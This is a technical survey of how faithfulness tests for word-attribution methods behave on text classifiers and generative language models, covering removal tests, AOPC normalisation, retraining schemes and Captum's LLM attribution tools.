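Infidelity depends heavily on the random changes the developer chooses, as the README network shows. For its first input, Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ a score of −0.592, but setting $x_1$ to zero changes the output by only −0.089, a squared error of 0.253. The scores of $x_2$ and $x_3$ match the effects of removing them, so a test that removes one of the three inputs at random has an infidelity of 0.084. If the test instead lowers each input by at most 10%, $x_1$ stays above $x_3$, so the network behaves linearly and the infidelity is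 exactly zero.

The same map can therefore be perfect for small changes and wrong about a deletion. For text models, slight noise on the embeddings is an easy test, and low infidelity under it is very weak evidence about the effect of deleting a word. Infidelity is also measured in squared units of the model's output, so if the output barely changes, any map with small scores gets a low infidelity. This probably explains why infidelity stayed low when Kokhlikyan and colleagues gave BERT random weights.

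### Sentences with holes

In a removal test, any change in the classifier's output is attributed to the missing words. This is valid only if the classifier handles the remaining text normally, but a sentence with missing words is an out-of-distribution input.

Crothers and colleagues give an example from the SST-2 film reviews. A BERT-type classifier labels the fragment "The beautiful images and solemn words" as positive, and Integrated Gradients ranks "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" highest. The table shows how the probability of "positive" changes as these words are replaced with the unknown-word token and, separately, as they are deleted.

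| Removed so far | Unknown-word token | Deleted |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| beautiful | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| and images | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| and solemn | 71.7% | 88.0% |
| and The | 86.0% | 94.2% |
| and "and" | 94.8% | 94.6% |

The classifier predicts a positive review throughout. Its confidence rises again after the third removal, and when only the word "words" is left, it assigns a probability of about 95% to the positive label. The map may well have found the right three words, but it gets a poor comprehensiveness score.

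Sufficiency goes wrong in the other direction. A map that ranked "words" first would get an excellent sufficiency score of 0.045, because the classifier keeps nearly all of its original probability when it sees only that word, even though the word expresses no opinion. A tester can catch this by running the classifier on a text of fillers only. If the classifier already gives a class 95% on that text, sufficiency scores for that class mean little.

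In 2018, Feng and colleagues repeatedly removed the least important word from a text and found that models stayed confident in their predictions even when the remaining words made no sense to people.

To see how much such quirks vary between models, Crothers and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on the same four datasets. They ranked the words with Integrated Gradients, using a zero baseline, and replaced them, starting with the highest-ranked, until the predicted class changed. Their fidelity score is 100% minus the average share of words replaced, and a text whose predicted class never changes scores zero. The F1 score in the table measures how well the classifier classifies the texts. Each cell gives BERT first and RoBERTa second.

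| Dataset | F1 | Fidelity | Texts whose class never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | 91.0 / 92.0 | 49.1 / 45.5 | 35.0% / 35.5% |
| Wikipedia toxic comments | 90.3 / 90.7 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 9.0% / 86.0% |
| Civil Comments | 83.6 / 83.0 | 10.3 / 5.0 | 88.0% / 94.0% |
| Climate-change tweets | 65.0 / 74.6 | 67.8 / 72.2 | 5.5% / 14.0% |

On the Wikipedia comments, the two classifiers are equally good, but BERT's fidelity score is more than twice RoBERTa's. The last column suggests that this is because BERT's prediction changed on far more texts, not because Integrated Gradients explains BERT better. RoBERTa's score of 11.8 comes from the 14% of texts whose class changed. Those texts average about 84, so RoBERTa changed its prediction after losing only 16% of the words on average. BERT's score of 30.4 is spread over 91% of the texts, and on those it had to lose about two thirds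 of the words on average.

About 91% of the comments in this dataset are harmless. If the tested sample had the same mix, most of BERT's changes must have been from "harmless" to "toxic", once most of the words were gone. Deleting words from a polite comment hardly ever makes it toxic, so BERT's higher fidelity came largely from mistakes on damaged text. Crothers and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa's low score could count as a strength, because it would be harder for an attacker to fool. They also doubt an earlier study that found lower faithfulness scores for RoBERTa and suggested that it might be less interpretable than BERT.

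As further evidence, they averaged the token vectors inside each model and found that masked texts moved away from the centre of the original dataset in every case. I find this less telling than the probabilities, because removing a text's content words *should* change its average vector. The movement shows that the text is unusual, but not that the model mishandles it.

Crothers and colleagues still consider removal tests meaningful for comparing explanations of one model. The same model quirks then affect every map's test, so a large difference between two methods probably comes from the maps themselves. A small difference is harder to interpret, because the quirks affect some words more than others.

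The choice of filler can reduce the damage. Edin and colleagues use the mask token, as Hase and colleagues recommended in 2021, except for GPT-2, which has no mask token, so they use the end-of-sequence token instead. Rather than remove whole tokens, Dhaini and colleagues' package uses "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which randomly drop some of the numbers in a token's embedding. Soft comprehensiveness drops more numbers from the tokens that the map ranks highly, and soft sufficiency drops more from the others.

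In their case study on film reviews, with a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, DeepLift got the best overall faithfulness scores. This is surprising because DeepLift did no better than chance when Mariotti and colleagues mixed favourable and unfavourable sentences. The two experiments used different models and tests, so their results don't contradict each other outright. The soft measures still give the model unfamiliar input, though of a different kind, because an embedding with some of its numbers missing doesn't belong to any word.

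### When every score has a different ceiling

Removal scores would be hard to compare between models even if no text were out of distribution. Edin and colleagues show this with four formulas, each of which takes four inputs, all equal to 1, and outputs 1. Removing an input sets it to 0. The formulas are small enough to try every order of removal and find the lowest and highest AOPC any map could get.

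| Output | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| $0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$ | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| $0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$ | 0.350 | 0.900 |
| $0.7(x_1 \text{ or } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ or } x_4)$ | 0.325 | 0.600 |
| $0.7(x_1 \text{ and } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ and } x_4)$ | 0.650 | 0.925 |

Everyone agrees that the right attributions for the two sums are the weights. A map that matches the weights exactly scores 0.75 on the first sum and 0.90 on the second. The second score is higher only because that sum depends mostly on one input. The other two rows are more extreme, because the worst possible ranking for the "and" formula scores 0.65, higher than the best possible ranking for the "or" formula.

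Their remedy is to measure where a map's score lies between the two limits for the same model and text:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}.$$

The correct maps for both sums now score 1. When the test removes the highest-ranked words first, a score of 1 means the order is the best possible and 0 means it is the worst.

Finding the limits takes the most computation, because even a 12-word text has 479 million possible orders. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds an order one word at a time and keeps only the best few partial orders at each step. Keeping $B$ partial orders for a text of $N$ words takes about $BN^2$ runs of the model, or 50,000 for 100 words when $B$ is 5. That took around a minute per text with BERT on a fast graphics card, and ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens. Five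 partial orders were enough on most datasets, but the AG News articles needed 1,000. Edin and colleagues suspect that the AG News classifiers depend on groups of words that matter only when they are deleted together.

The limits on AOPC differed a lot across twelve public classifiers based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa trained on IMDB and around 0.8 for a BERT trained on Yelp, so a score of 0.25 is close to the maximum for the RoBERTa but poor for the BERT.

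Normalising changed which models looked easiest to explain. On the same short reviews, DecompX, a method that traces each token's share through every part of a transformer, scored 0.61 on the BERT trained on Yelp and 0.51 on the BERT trained on IMDB. Normalisation reversed the order, with scores of 0.69 for the Yelp model and 0.84 for the IMDB model. The rankings of attribution methods on a single model changed much less. The table gives the rank correlation between comprehensiveness scores before and after normalisation on longer texts, where 1 means an unchanged order.

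| Dataset | Ranking of models | Ranking of methods |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.90 |

For one text and one model, normalising can't change the ranking of methods, because it shifts and scales every score by the same amounts. The small changes in the last column come from averaging over texts with different limits. A developer comparing several Captum methods on one classifier can therefore usually skip this step.

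The repair matters for claims that a new training method makes a model more interpretable. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that compared raw AOPC scores across models, and they think the conclusions may need to be re-examined. Their measure still has the other problem. It finds the limits by masking words, so a classifier's odd reactions to masks affect both the limits and the score.

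### Retraining after the words are gone

In a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", the tester makes a map for every text in the dataset, removes the top-ranked words from each and trains a new model on what is left. The new model has seen only damaged texts, so unfamiliar input can't explain its errors. If accuracy collapses, the maps must have found the informative words.

When Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR in 2019, many popular attribution methods did no better than random removal. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that the test itself causes much of this failure.

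Their main complaint is about negative scores. Suppose that every film review contains some praise and some criticism, and that a perfect map gives positive scores to the words that support the predicted class and negative scores to the words that oppose it. Removing the highest-scoring words leaves only praise in the negative reviews and only criticism in the positive ones. A new classifier can easily learn this reversed rule and stay accurate, so by ROAR's measure the perfect map identified no important words.

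Cai and colleagues removed 90% of the features from the images and show the effect on a picture of a kite. Parts of the kite had negative scores and remained. When they ranked the features by the absolute value of their scores instead, those parts disappeared, and the retrained model's accuracy fell to 6% below the result for random removal.

Ranking by absolute value doesn't help with redundant words. If a classifier uses "awful" and ignores "dreadful", a faithful map highlights only "awful". A model retrained without that word learns to use "dreadful" and remains accurate. The test has therefore measured whether useful information is left in the data, not which words the original classifier used. To address this, Madsen and colleagues' recursive version of ROAR computes new maps after each round of removal and retraining, so "dreadful" can be ranked highly once the retrained model depends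 on it.

Cai and colleagues prefer the reverse test, which keeps the top-ranked words, removes the rest and then retrains the classifier. A map does well if the words it selects are enough to classify the texts, so losing "dreadful" doesn't matter if "awful" is still there. For the same reason, the test can't detect that a map has missed a word the classifier used if the words kept carry the same information.

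Retraining is also slow, because it needs maps for the whole training set and not just for the test texts. Cai and colleagues therefore propose freezing all of the original model except the final classifier layer and training only that layer on the reduced texts. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this is 100 times faster than full retraining. It also keeps the test closer to the model that the maps describe. A fully retrained model may use different words from the original, as the experiments with random seeds showed, which would make it a poor test of the original's maps.

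Researchers can also train the classifier to handle missing words before the removal test. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2024), Madsen and colleagues do this by fine-tuning it on texts with randomly masked words. This seems the cleanest solution for a new classifier, because the test runs on the same model that makes the predictions, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain a classifier already in use.

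### Explanations that search for a high score

Sequential Integrated Gradients did well in Enguehard's experiments partly because it resembles the test. When a test removes only the top word, the drop it records is exactly the score that ablation computes for that word, so no other method can beat ablation. Such a test measures only how closely a method agrees with ablation, even if the result is called "faithfulness".

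*EvoDropX* (Singh and Ryan, 2026) uses the test score itself as the goal. The score is the symmetric relevance gain (SRG), which is the area between the curve for removing the least important words first and the curve for removing the most important words first. Apart from details in how the area is computed, SRG is the AOPC from the top minus the AOPC from the bottom. The invented sentence has an SRG of 0.374 − 0.106 = 0.268.

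EvoDropX searches for the removal order with the highest SRG. It starts with the words in their original order and creates 400 small programs that each move some words earlier or later. It keeps and recombines the programs whose orders score best, makes random changes to some of them, and repeats this for up to 200 generations. It removes a word by setting its embedding to zero.

The method then turns the best removal order into a map by dividing each fall in probability equally among all the words removed so far. In the invented sentence, removing "dull" lowers the probability by 0.04, and removing "lifeless" lowers it by another 0.42, which the two words share. After the small changes at the end, "dull" gets 0.25 and "lifeless" gets 0.21. This is a sensible way to treat two redundant words, and better than giving nearly all the credit to the one removed second.

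Singh and Ryan compared EvoDropX with six other methods on three datasets and three models, using 80 correctly classified positive texts for each combination. The average SRG on IMDB reviews with BERT was as follows.

| Method | SRG |
|---|---|
| EvoDropX | 0.76 |
| LIME | 0.44 |
| Integrated Gradients × input | 0.41 |
| AttnLRP | 0.39 |
| SHAP | 0.30 |
| Gradient | 0.05 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.01 |

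EvoDropX had the highest SRG in all nine combinations. It would have been alarming if it hadn't, since it is the only method in the table that tries to maximise SRG. (The 0.01 for Integrated Gradients probably refers to average slopes without the usual multiplier, which would make "Integrated Gradients × input", with 0.41, the standard method.)

Edin and colleagues also search for the removal order with the most extreme score, using beam search, but they use the result as a ceiling against which to judge explanations. Seen this way, the gap between 0.76 and 0.44 is a useful estimate of how far LIME falls short of the best possible order, but it isn't evidence that the best order explains the model. EvoDropX also needs far more computation to find the ceiling. By its paper's formula, one search on a 54-token review takes about 4.3 million runs of the model, compared with roughly 15,000 for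 a beam search with five partial orders.

A search can't distinguish words the model relied on from words whose removal merely confuses it. In one IMDB review, EvoDropX removed "wonderful" and "film" first, followed by "that", "mixes", "and", "in", "that" and "makes". Across the datasets, it ranked pronouns and prepositions higher than AttnLRP did. Singh and Ryan conclude that EvoDropX captures how a sentence's parts fit together, and that the model needs this structure. That may be true, but removing connecting words also breaks the grammar. A search rewarded for lowering the probability would pick them for that reason alone, and the SRG score would be the same under either explanation.

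Cai and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Wang and Wang that makes this objection more generally. It argues that ranking words to maximise the change in prediction is a different problem from describing how the model reached its original prediction. Crothers and colleagues similarly point out that removing a few carefully chosen words to change the class is a known way to attack a classifier.

EvoDropX shows, for each text, that removing a particular short list of words changes the prediction. On SST-2 with BERT, it had to remove an average of 5.1 words, compared with 11.7 for LIME. A developer can check such a list by running the model once with those words removed, without trusting the method that produced it.

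### A filter and a narrow win

The circularity is easier to miss when the test is only one part of a method. *Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025) explains a prediction by comparing the vectors inside the model with those from a reference text to which the model gives a probability below 0.001 for the class in question. For each token and layer, it multiplies the difference by the gradient and by the attention that the token receives. Repeating this with 30 reference texts gives 30 candidate maps.

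Contrast-CAT then tests each candidate map by removing its top-ranked tokens one by one and recording the average fall in probability. It keeps only the maps whose fall is at least one standard deviation above the mean, or about five of the 30 if the falls follow a bell curve. The method averages these maps, and Han and colleagues evaluate the result using the same measure.

The Contrast-CAT paper reports that the method's AOPC is on average 1.30 times that of the best competitor for BERT on four datasets. Its appendix breaks the score down by component.

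| Version | Average AOPC |
|---|---|
| One reference text | 0.456 |
| Several reference texts | 0.506 |
| Several texts and attention | 0.556 |
| Several texts, attention and the filter | 0.696 |

The best competing score on each dataset averages 0.540, so Contrast-CAT's lead without the filter is about 3%, and the filter accounts for nearly all of the rest. The competing methods had no such filter. Adding noise to any of them, generating 30 maps and keeping the five that do best in a removal test would probably raise its score too.

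A developer who needs a short list of influential words still has good reason to filter out maps that fail a removal test. But maps chosen that way need a different test to show that they are faithful. Planting tokens and measuring precision at $k$ would work, because it doesn't involve removing anything.

*PR-XAI* (Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht, 2026) treats each token in each layer as a point in a network and links the points by attention multiplied by its gradient. It then runs PageRank, an algorithm devised to rank web pages, so a token ranks highly if it has strong links to other highly ranked tokens. The method itself involves no removal test, but the paper uses one to compare it with other methods, including Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP, which were run through Captum. The table gives the AOPC when the top tokens are masked.

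| Dataset | PR-AG, the best version | Best competitor | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.412 | 0.405 (AttCAT) | 0.401 |
| IMDB | 0.380 | 0.371 (AttCAT) | 0.350 |
| Yelp | 0.437 | 0.443 (PartialLRP) | 0.409 |
| Amazon | 0.443 | 0.434 (Integrated Gradients) | 0.434 |
| AG News | 0.402 | 0.396 (DecompX) | 0.393 |

PR-AG leads on four of the five datasets, but never by more than 0.009. Azarkhalili and colleagues found these differences statistically significant. The order would therefore probably be the same on more texts from the same datasets with the same classifiers, but it might change with a different classifier.

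Both papers test AttCAT, which combines attention with gradients and internal vectors. On IMDB with BERT, Han and colleagues report an AOPC of 0.644 for it and Azarkhalili and colleagues report 0.371, though both average over removals of 10% to 90% of the tokens. The difference of 0.273 is 30 times PR-AG's lead on that dataset, and presumably comes from the particular BERT model each team used and how they removed the tokens.

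The ranking of methods also differs between papers. On IMDB, Azarkhalili and colleagues scored DecompX slightly below Integrated Gradients, at 0.343 and 0.350. Edin and colleagues, using a different BERT trained on IMDB, found 0.60 for DecompX and 0.31 for Integrated Gradients on longer IMDB reviews. Both teams masked the tokens. A developer choosing a method would learn more from an hour of testing on their own classifier than from either table.

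### One word, several words and words that replace each other

Removal tests are most trustworthy when the question is narrow. If a classifier labels "a dull and lifeless film" negative with a probability of 0.96, and 0.92 without "dull", then the negative prediction doesn't depend on the presence of "dull". This is a direct observation of the model, since the attribution map was used only to choose which word to remove.

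A large fall in probability is harder to interpret, because the gap left by the word may have caused it. The developer can delete the word, mask it, and replace it with a neutral word that fits the grammar, such as "long" for "dull". If the probability falls in all three versions, the loss of that word is the most likely cause. The developer can also remove an unimportant word of the same type for comparison. If removing "film" lowers the probability as much as removing "dull", the test is mostly measuring damage to the sentence.

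Masking several words at once measures their joint effect. Masking "dull" and "lifeless" together lowers the probability by 0.46, which shows that the prediction depends on at least one of them or on some combination of the two, but not how to divide the 0.46 between them. A long list can also include words that contribute nothing. If masking ten words changes the class, masking three of them might have been enough, and the developer can check by putting the words back one at a time.

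Redundant words are the hardest case for a ranked list. In the four-input "or" formula that Edin and colleagues use, removing any single input changes nothing, so an ablation map scores all four zero. Even the best possible order starts with a removal that has no effect. They show that no scores can satisfy another faithfulness test, sensitivity-n, for two inputs joined by "or". The test requires each score to equal the effect of removing that input, which is 0, and the two scores to add up to the effect of removing both, which is 1.

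A developer can detect a redundant pair by comparing the joint effect with the separate ones. Let $\Delta$ be the fall in probability when the named words disappear. The interaction is

$$I(a,b) = \Delta(a,b) - \Delta(a) - \Delta(b).$$

If masking "lifeless" alone lowers the probability by 0.03, the interaction in the invented sentence is 0.46 − 0.04 − 0.03 = 0.39. A large positive value means that each word makes up for the loss of the other. A value near zero means that the effects add up. A negative value means that the words work together, so removing either one causes most of the drop in probability.

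Checking every pair in a 20-token text takes 211 runs of the model, including the original text and the single removals. Shapley Value Sampling needs more than that with Captum's default settings. Checking pairs still fails if a review contains three insults and any one of them is enough to keep the prediction, because removing two leaves the third. Testing all groups of three adds 1,140 runs. A beam search like the one Edin and colleagues use can look for larger groups with about 2,000 runs, but the developer then has to check that the words it finds are evidence for the class and not just words whose removal leaves a sentence the classifier can't handle.

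## Prompts to generative language models: attribution without a fixed classifier

A BERT classifier has one logit per class, so a developer only has to choose which logit to explain. A generative language model has no class logits. It classifies a review when prompted to, and the "class" is whatever text it generates next. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, for example, Huang and Chan (2026) prompted Llama and Mistral models to label film reviews with only "Positive" or "Negative".

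### The answer as the target

At each step, a generative model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To get an attribution, the developer picks an answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and explains its log-probability given the prompt $x$:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Differences in log-probability correspond to ratios of probabilities, so a feature with an ablation score of 0.69 doubles the probability of the answer, and one with a score of −0.69 halves it.

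The instructions are now part of the input and can get high scores for reasons unrelated to the review. Suppose a model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.90 and "Negative" 0.05. Without the instruction to reply in one word, it often starts a full sentence, and the probabilities fall to 0.30 and 0.02. Explaining the log-probability of "Positive" gives the instruction a score of 1.10, although the ratio between the two labels' probabilities has only fallen from 18 to 15. Explaining the log-probability of "Positive" minus that of "Negative" gives the instruction a score of 0.18, which is closer to what most people want to know.

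*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes support for custom targets, but Captum's source code accepts only the log-probability or probability of an answer and lists custom targets as still to do. A developer comparing two labels can instead explain each one separately with the same baselines and subtract the scores. This works for ablation, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients because all three are linear.

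### Dave from Palm Coast

Captum's tutorial on generative models prompts a Llama 2 chat model with an unfinished text about Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, which stops just before his personal interests. The model continues with travel, golf and hiking. The tutorial then computes attributions for a different continuation, about playing guitar, hiking and family. It says the scores are mostly positive because the model would write this continuation on its own. The printed output doesn't support that claim, but the example shows that developers can choose any text as the target.

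Single tokens make poor features here because the tokenizer cuts "Palm" into "Pal" and "m", and removing either piece leaves the name of a city that doesn't exist. Captum therefore lets the developer write a template, "{} lives in {}, {} and is a {}. {} personal interests include", and fill the gaps with "Dave", "Palm Coast", "FL", "lawyer" and "His". Captum scores only these five values and keeps the fixed words, such as "lives in", in every version of the prompt.

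By default, Captum replaces a removed value with an empty string, which can leave a sentence without a subject. The tutorial instead supplies the replacements "Sarah", "Seattle", "WA", "doctor" and "Her". Replacing one value at a time still produces mismatches such as "Palm Coast, WA" or "Sarah" with the pronoun "His", so the tutorial groups the name with the pronoun and the city with the state. This leaves three features, which is few enough to compute exact Shapley values.

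Deleting "Dave" measures a different effect from replacing it with "Sarah". Suppose the log-probability of "golf" is −2.0 with Dave, −2.1 with Sarah and −3.5 with no name. Dave then scores 0.1 when replaced with Sarah and 1.5 when deleted. The first score measures the effect of Dave compared with Sarah. The second also includes the effect of having any name there and the damage that deletion does to the sentence. A score near zero against Sarah doesn't show that the model ignores names, since both names may raise the probability of golf equally. In the tutorial, Palm Coast gets a negative score for hiking when the replacement is Seattle, but Seattle's own association with hiking could produce that result.

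The developer can supply several replacements to depend less on any one of them. The tutorial lists four name-and-pronoun pairs, two places and five occupations, which make 40 combinations, but averages over only three random draws. Two of the four names are male, so the name's score mixes a comparison between men and women with a comparison between Dave and other men. One pair also starts the second sentence with a lower-case "her", which could affect the model. A developer testing for a gender association should compare matched prompts that differ only in gender.

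Miglani and colleagues report Shapley values for the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking".

| Feature | Golfing | Hiking | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 |
| Palm Coast | 1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 |
| FL | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 |
| lawyer | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.03 |
| His | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 |

If these scores use log-probabilities, as Captum does by default, Palm Coast on average almost triples the probability of golfing. But its three scores add up to −0.07, so a map of the whole answer could show the city as irrelevant. Captum calculates the hiking scores with "playing golf" already in the answer, so they don't show how the city affects hiking as a first choice.

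In a second example, Miglani and colleagues put four labelled sample reviews in the prompt before a favourable review and score each sample's effect on the answer "Positive". All four samples lowered the probability of that answer, and the only positive sample lowered it most (−0.28). Together they scored −0.56, which means the probability was 43% lower than without samples. The scores don't show whether the model became more likely to answer "Negative" or to phrase its answer another way.

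### Two classes, and none for remote models

Captum has separate classes for perturbation and gradient methods. Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* describes both, and the source code lists the methods each class accepts.

| | LLMAttribution | LLMGradientAttribution |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Feature Ablation, exact and sampled Shapley values, LIME, KernelSHAP | Integrated Gradients, Input X Gradient, GradientShap, all at a chosen layer |
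| Features | tokens or template values | tokens only |
| Scores for each answer token | yes, except LIME and KernelSHAP | yes |

The tutorial mentions only Integrated Gradients for the gradient class, so it may describe an earlier version. Both classes assign scores only to parts of the prompt, so if "golf" in the output makes "hiking" more likely to follow, neither class shows it. Integrated Gradients and GradientShap also need a baseline, but most generative language models have no trained mask token to use as one.

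Long prompts take a lot of computation to attribute. Ablating every token of a 500-token prompt takes 501 runs, each on about 500 tokens, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. Ablating the five values in a template takes six runs. The gradient class repeats its calculation for every answer token. Integrated Gradients with 50 steps therefore needs 750 forward and backward passes for a 15-token answer, compared with 50 for a one-token label. On IMDB reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama, Huang and Chan measured 0.63 seconds per review for Input X Gradient and 6.45 for Integrated Gradients with 16 steps. Value Zeroing, which blanks out one token's internal vector at a time, took 45 seconds.

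Captum 0.9.0 doesn't appear to support models that run on someone else's server. The GitHub user saichandrapandraju (2025) proposed a class for this in *Add Remote LLM Support for Perturbation-Based Attribution via RemoteLLMAttribution and VLLMProvider*, but neither Captum's documentation nor the 0.9.0 package description, *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, mentions one. The existing perturbation class needs direct access to the model because it calls the model's functions. If a remote service returns the log-probability of a chosen answer, a developer can do the ablation manually by sending each altered prompt and subtracting the answer's log-probability from its value under the original prompt.

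### When a metric rewards keeping more words

Two common faithfulness metrics for generative models, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, adapt sufficiency and comprehensiveness. They need scores between 0 and 1. For Soft-NS, a random draw keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to its score and otherwise sets the whole embedding to zero. Soft-NC reverses the probabilities, so that high-scoring tokens are the most likely to disappear. The tester then measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If $D_0$ is the distance when every embedding is zero, then

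$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\; D_0 - D_{\text{kept}})}{D_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{D_{\text{removed}}}{D_0}.$$

Higher values are better for both metrics. But the expected number of tokens that Soft-NS keeps is the sum of the map's scores. If a map gives every word 0.8, Soft-NS keeps 80% of the text on average, so the model's output will probably change little, even though the map doesn't distinguish between the words. Huang and Chan found this effect on IMDB reviews with Llama.

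| Method | Average words kept | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Input X Gradient | 19 | 0.086 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients and attention. Grad-ELLM also keeps far more words than the other methods.

Their correction raises all the scores in a map to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

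$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

Suppose one method gives two words scores of 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.4, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.6. Raising the first method's scores to the power $\alpha = 0.5$ gives 0.8 and 0.4, so both methods now keep 60% of the words on average. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95% and report the area under the resulting curve.

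The correction equalises the amount of text but doesn't remove every effect of scale. Halving scores of 0.8 and 0.4 leaves their ranking and proportions unchanged, but correcting the halved map back to an average of 0.6 gives about 0.69 and 0.51, which separates the words less clearly than the original scores did. The result therefore depends on how the tester fits each method's scores into the range from 0 to 1. If a method produces negative scores, the tester must also decide how to handle them.

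The table gives corrected results averaged over five datasets. Each cell has the averages for the two models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral, with the lower average first.

| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.365, 0.427 | 0.499, 0.779 |
| Plain gradient | 0.467, 0.500 | 0.490, 0.878 |
| Input X Gradient | 0.467, 0.504 | 0.493, 0.878 |
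| Integrated Gradients | 0.458, 0.504 | 0.499, 0.864 |
| DeepLift | 0.460, 0.505 | 0.517, 0.887 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.454, 0.487 | 0.520, 0.919 |

Random scores now come last on sufficiency, as they should, and the four gradient methods in Captum are nearly tied. Grad-ELLM leads on comprehensiveness, but the evidence for this lead is weak. Its larger lead, 0.919 against 0.887, comes entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Without BoolQ, Value Zeroing would be first on that model and Grad-ELLM fourth. Huang and Chan also used these metrics to choose how many layers Grad-ELLM would use for each dataset and model, while most competing methods kept their default settings.

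On comprehensiveness, random scores beat all four of the Captum methods in the table on the SST2 film-review sentences, with both models. On sufficiency, the four methods beat random scores on every dataset, but on SST2 with Llama most of that advantage appeared only when half or more of the words remained. A map that colours five words in a long review shows far fewer than half. Huang and Chan don't know whether the models need more context to do the task or whether the methods rank the top words in the wrong order.

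They also ran ordinary deletion and insertion tests, counting how often the label changed. On IMDB, deleting the words that Integrated Gradients ranked highest changed the label slightly less often than deleting random words, on both models. Adding those words to an empty review restored the label sooner than adding random ones. Both results could be right if a long review contains plenty of evidence for its label, because the top words can then be enough without being necessary.

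### HETA and probabilistic attribution

HETA, the method that Pramanik and colleagues designed for generative models, multiplies one quantity by a weighted sum of two others:

$$\mathrm{score}_i = M_i\,(0.5\,S_i + 0.5\,I_i).$$

$M_i$ estimates how much information flows through the attention layers from token $i$ to the position where the model predicts the answer. $S_i$ is based on second derivatives, which measure how fast the gradient changes. $I_i$ measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change when token $i$ is masked, so this part of HETA is a form of ablation.

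Pramanik and colleagues add the second derivatives because a gradient can be zero even if a larger change to the input would affect the output. This helps where a function has a peak or a trough, but not where it is flat, as in their own example of $\log(1 + e^z)$ for very negative $z$. At $z = -10$, the slope and the second derivative are both about 0.00005, so neither can be used to tell that the function rises at larger $z$. In such regions, HETA has to rely on the masking term.

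HETA scored 10.3 on Soft-NC, against 1.87 for Integrated Gradients, when tested with GPT-J on a dataset of related words separated by distracting sentences. These results come from the uncorrected metrics, so HETA's lead could partly reflect how much text each method keeps. HETA's Soft-NS was 2.31, and some competitors scored below zero. Soft-NS must fall between 0 and 1 under the formula above, so Pramanik and colleagues must have used another formula or scale, and their figures can't be compared with Huang and Chan's.

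Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, extend the comparison between Dave and Sarah to every possible replacement. Their score for the token at position $i$ of a prompt $p$ with response $r$ is

$$A_i = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_{v} P(r \mid p_{i \to v})\; P(v \mid \text{rest of } p)},$$

where $p_{i \to v}$ is the prompt with token $v$ at position $i$. The denominator averages the probability of the response over the whole vocabulary, weighting each replacement by how well the model thinks it fits the rest of the prompt. Suppose only Dave, Sarah and John fit, with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the probability of "golf" is 0.12, 0.06 and 0.09 respectively. The average is 0.087, so Dave scores 0.32. Against Sarah alone, he would score 0.69.

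This avoids both the gap in the sentence and the arbitrary choice of one replacement. But a token that the rest of the prompt makes predictable scores close to zero, because the average consists mostly of the token itself. If only "Coast" fits after "Palm", "Coast" scores almost nothing, even if the model can't identify the city without it. The method also takes a lot of compute. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it has to evaluate a million altered prompts, so Shilpika and colleagues suggest limiting the sum to the most likely tokens.

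In the most practical example from Shilpika and colleagues, a prompt gives a "Passage" about the Cassini space probe and asks when it was launched. A small Llama model answered "1997" but then rambled. The second half of the word "Passage" had a negative score, and the model ranked the ending of "Sentence" higher in that position. This suggested changing the word to "Sentence", and when they did, the answer became more coherent.

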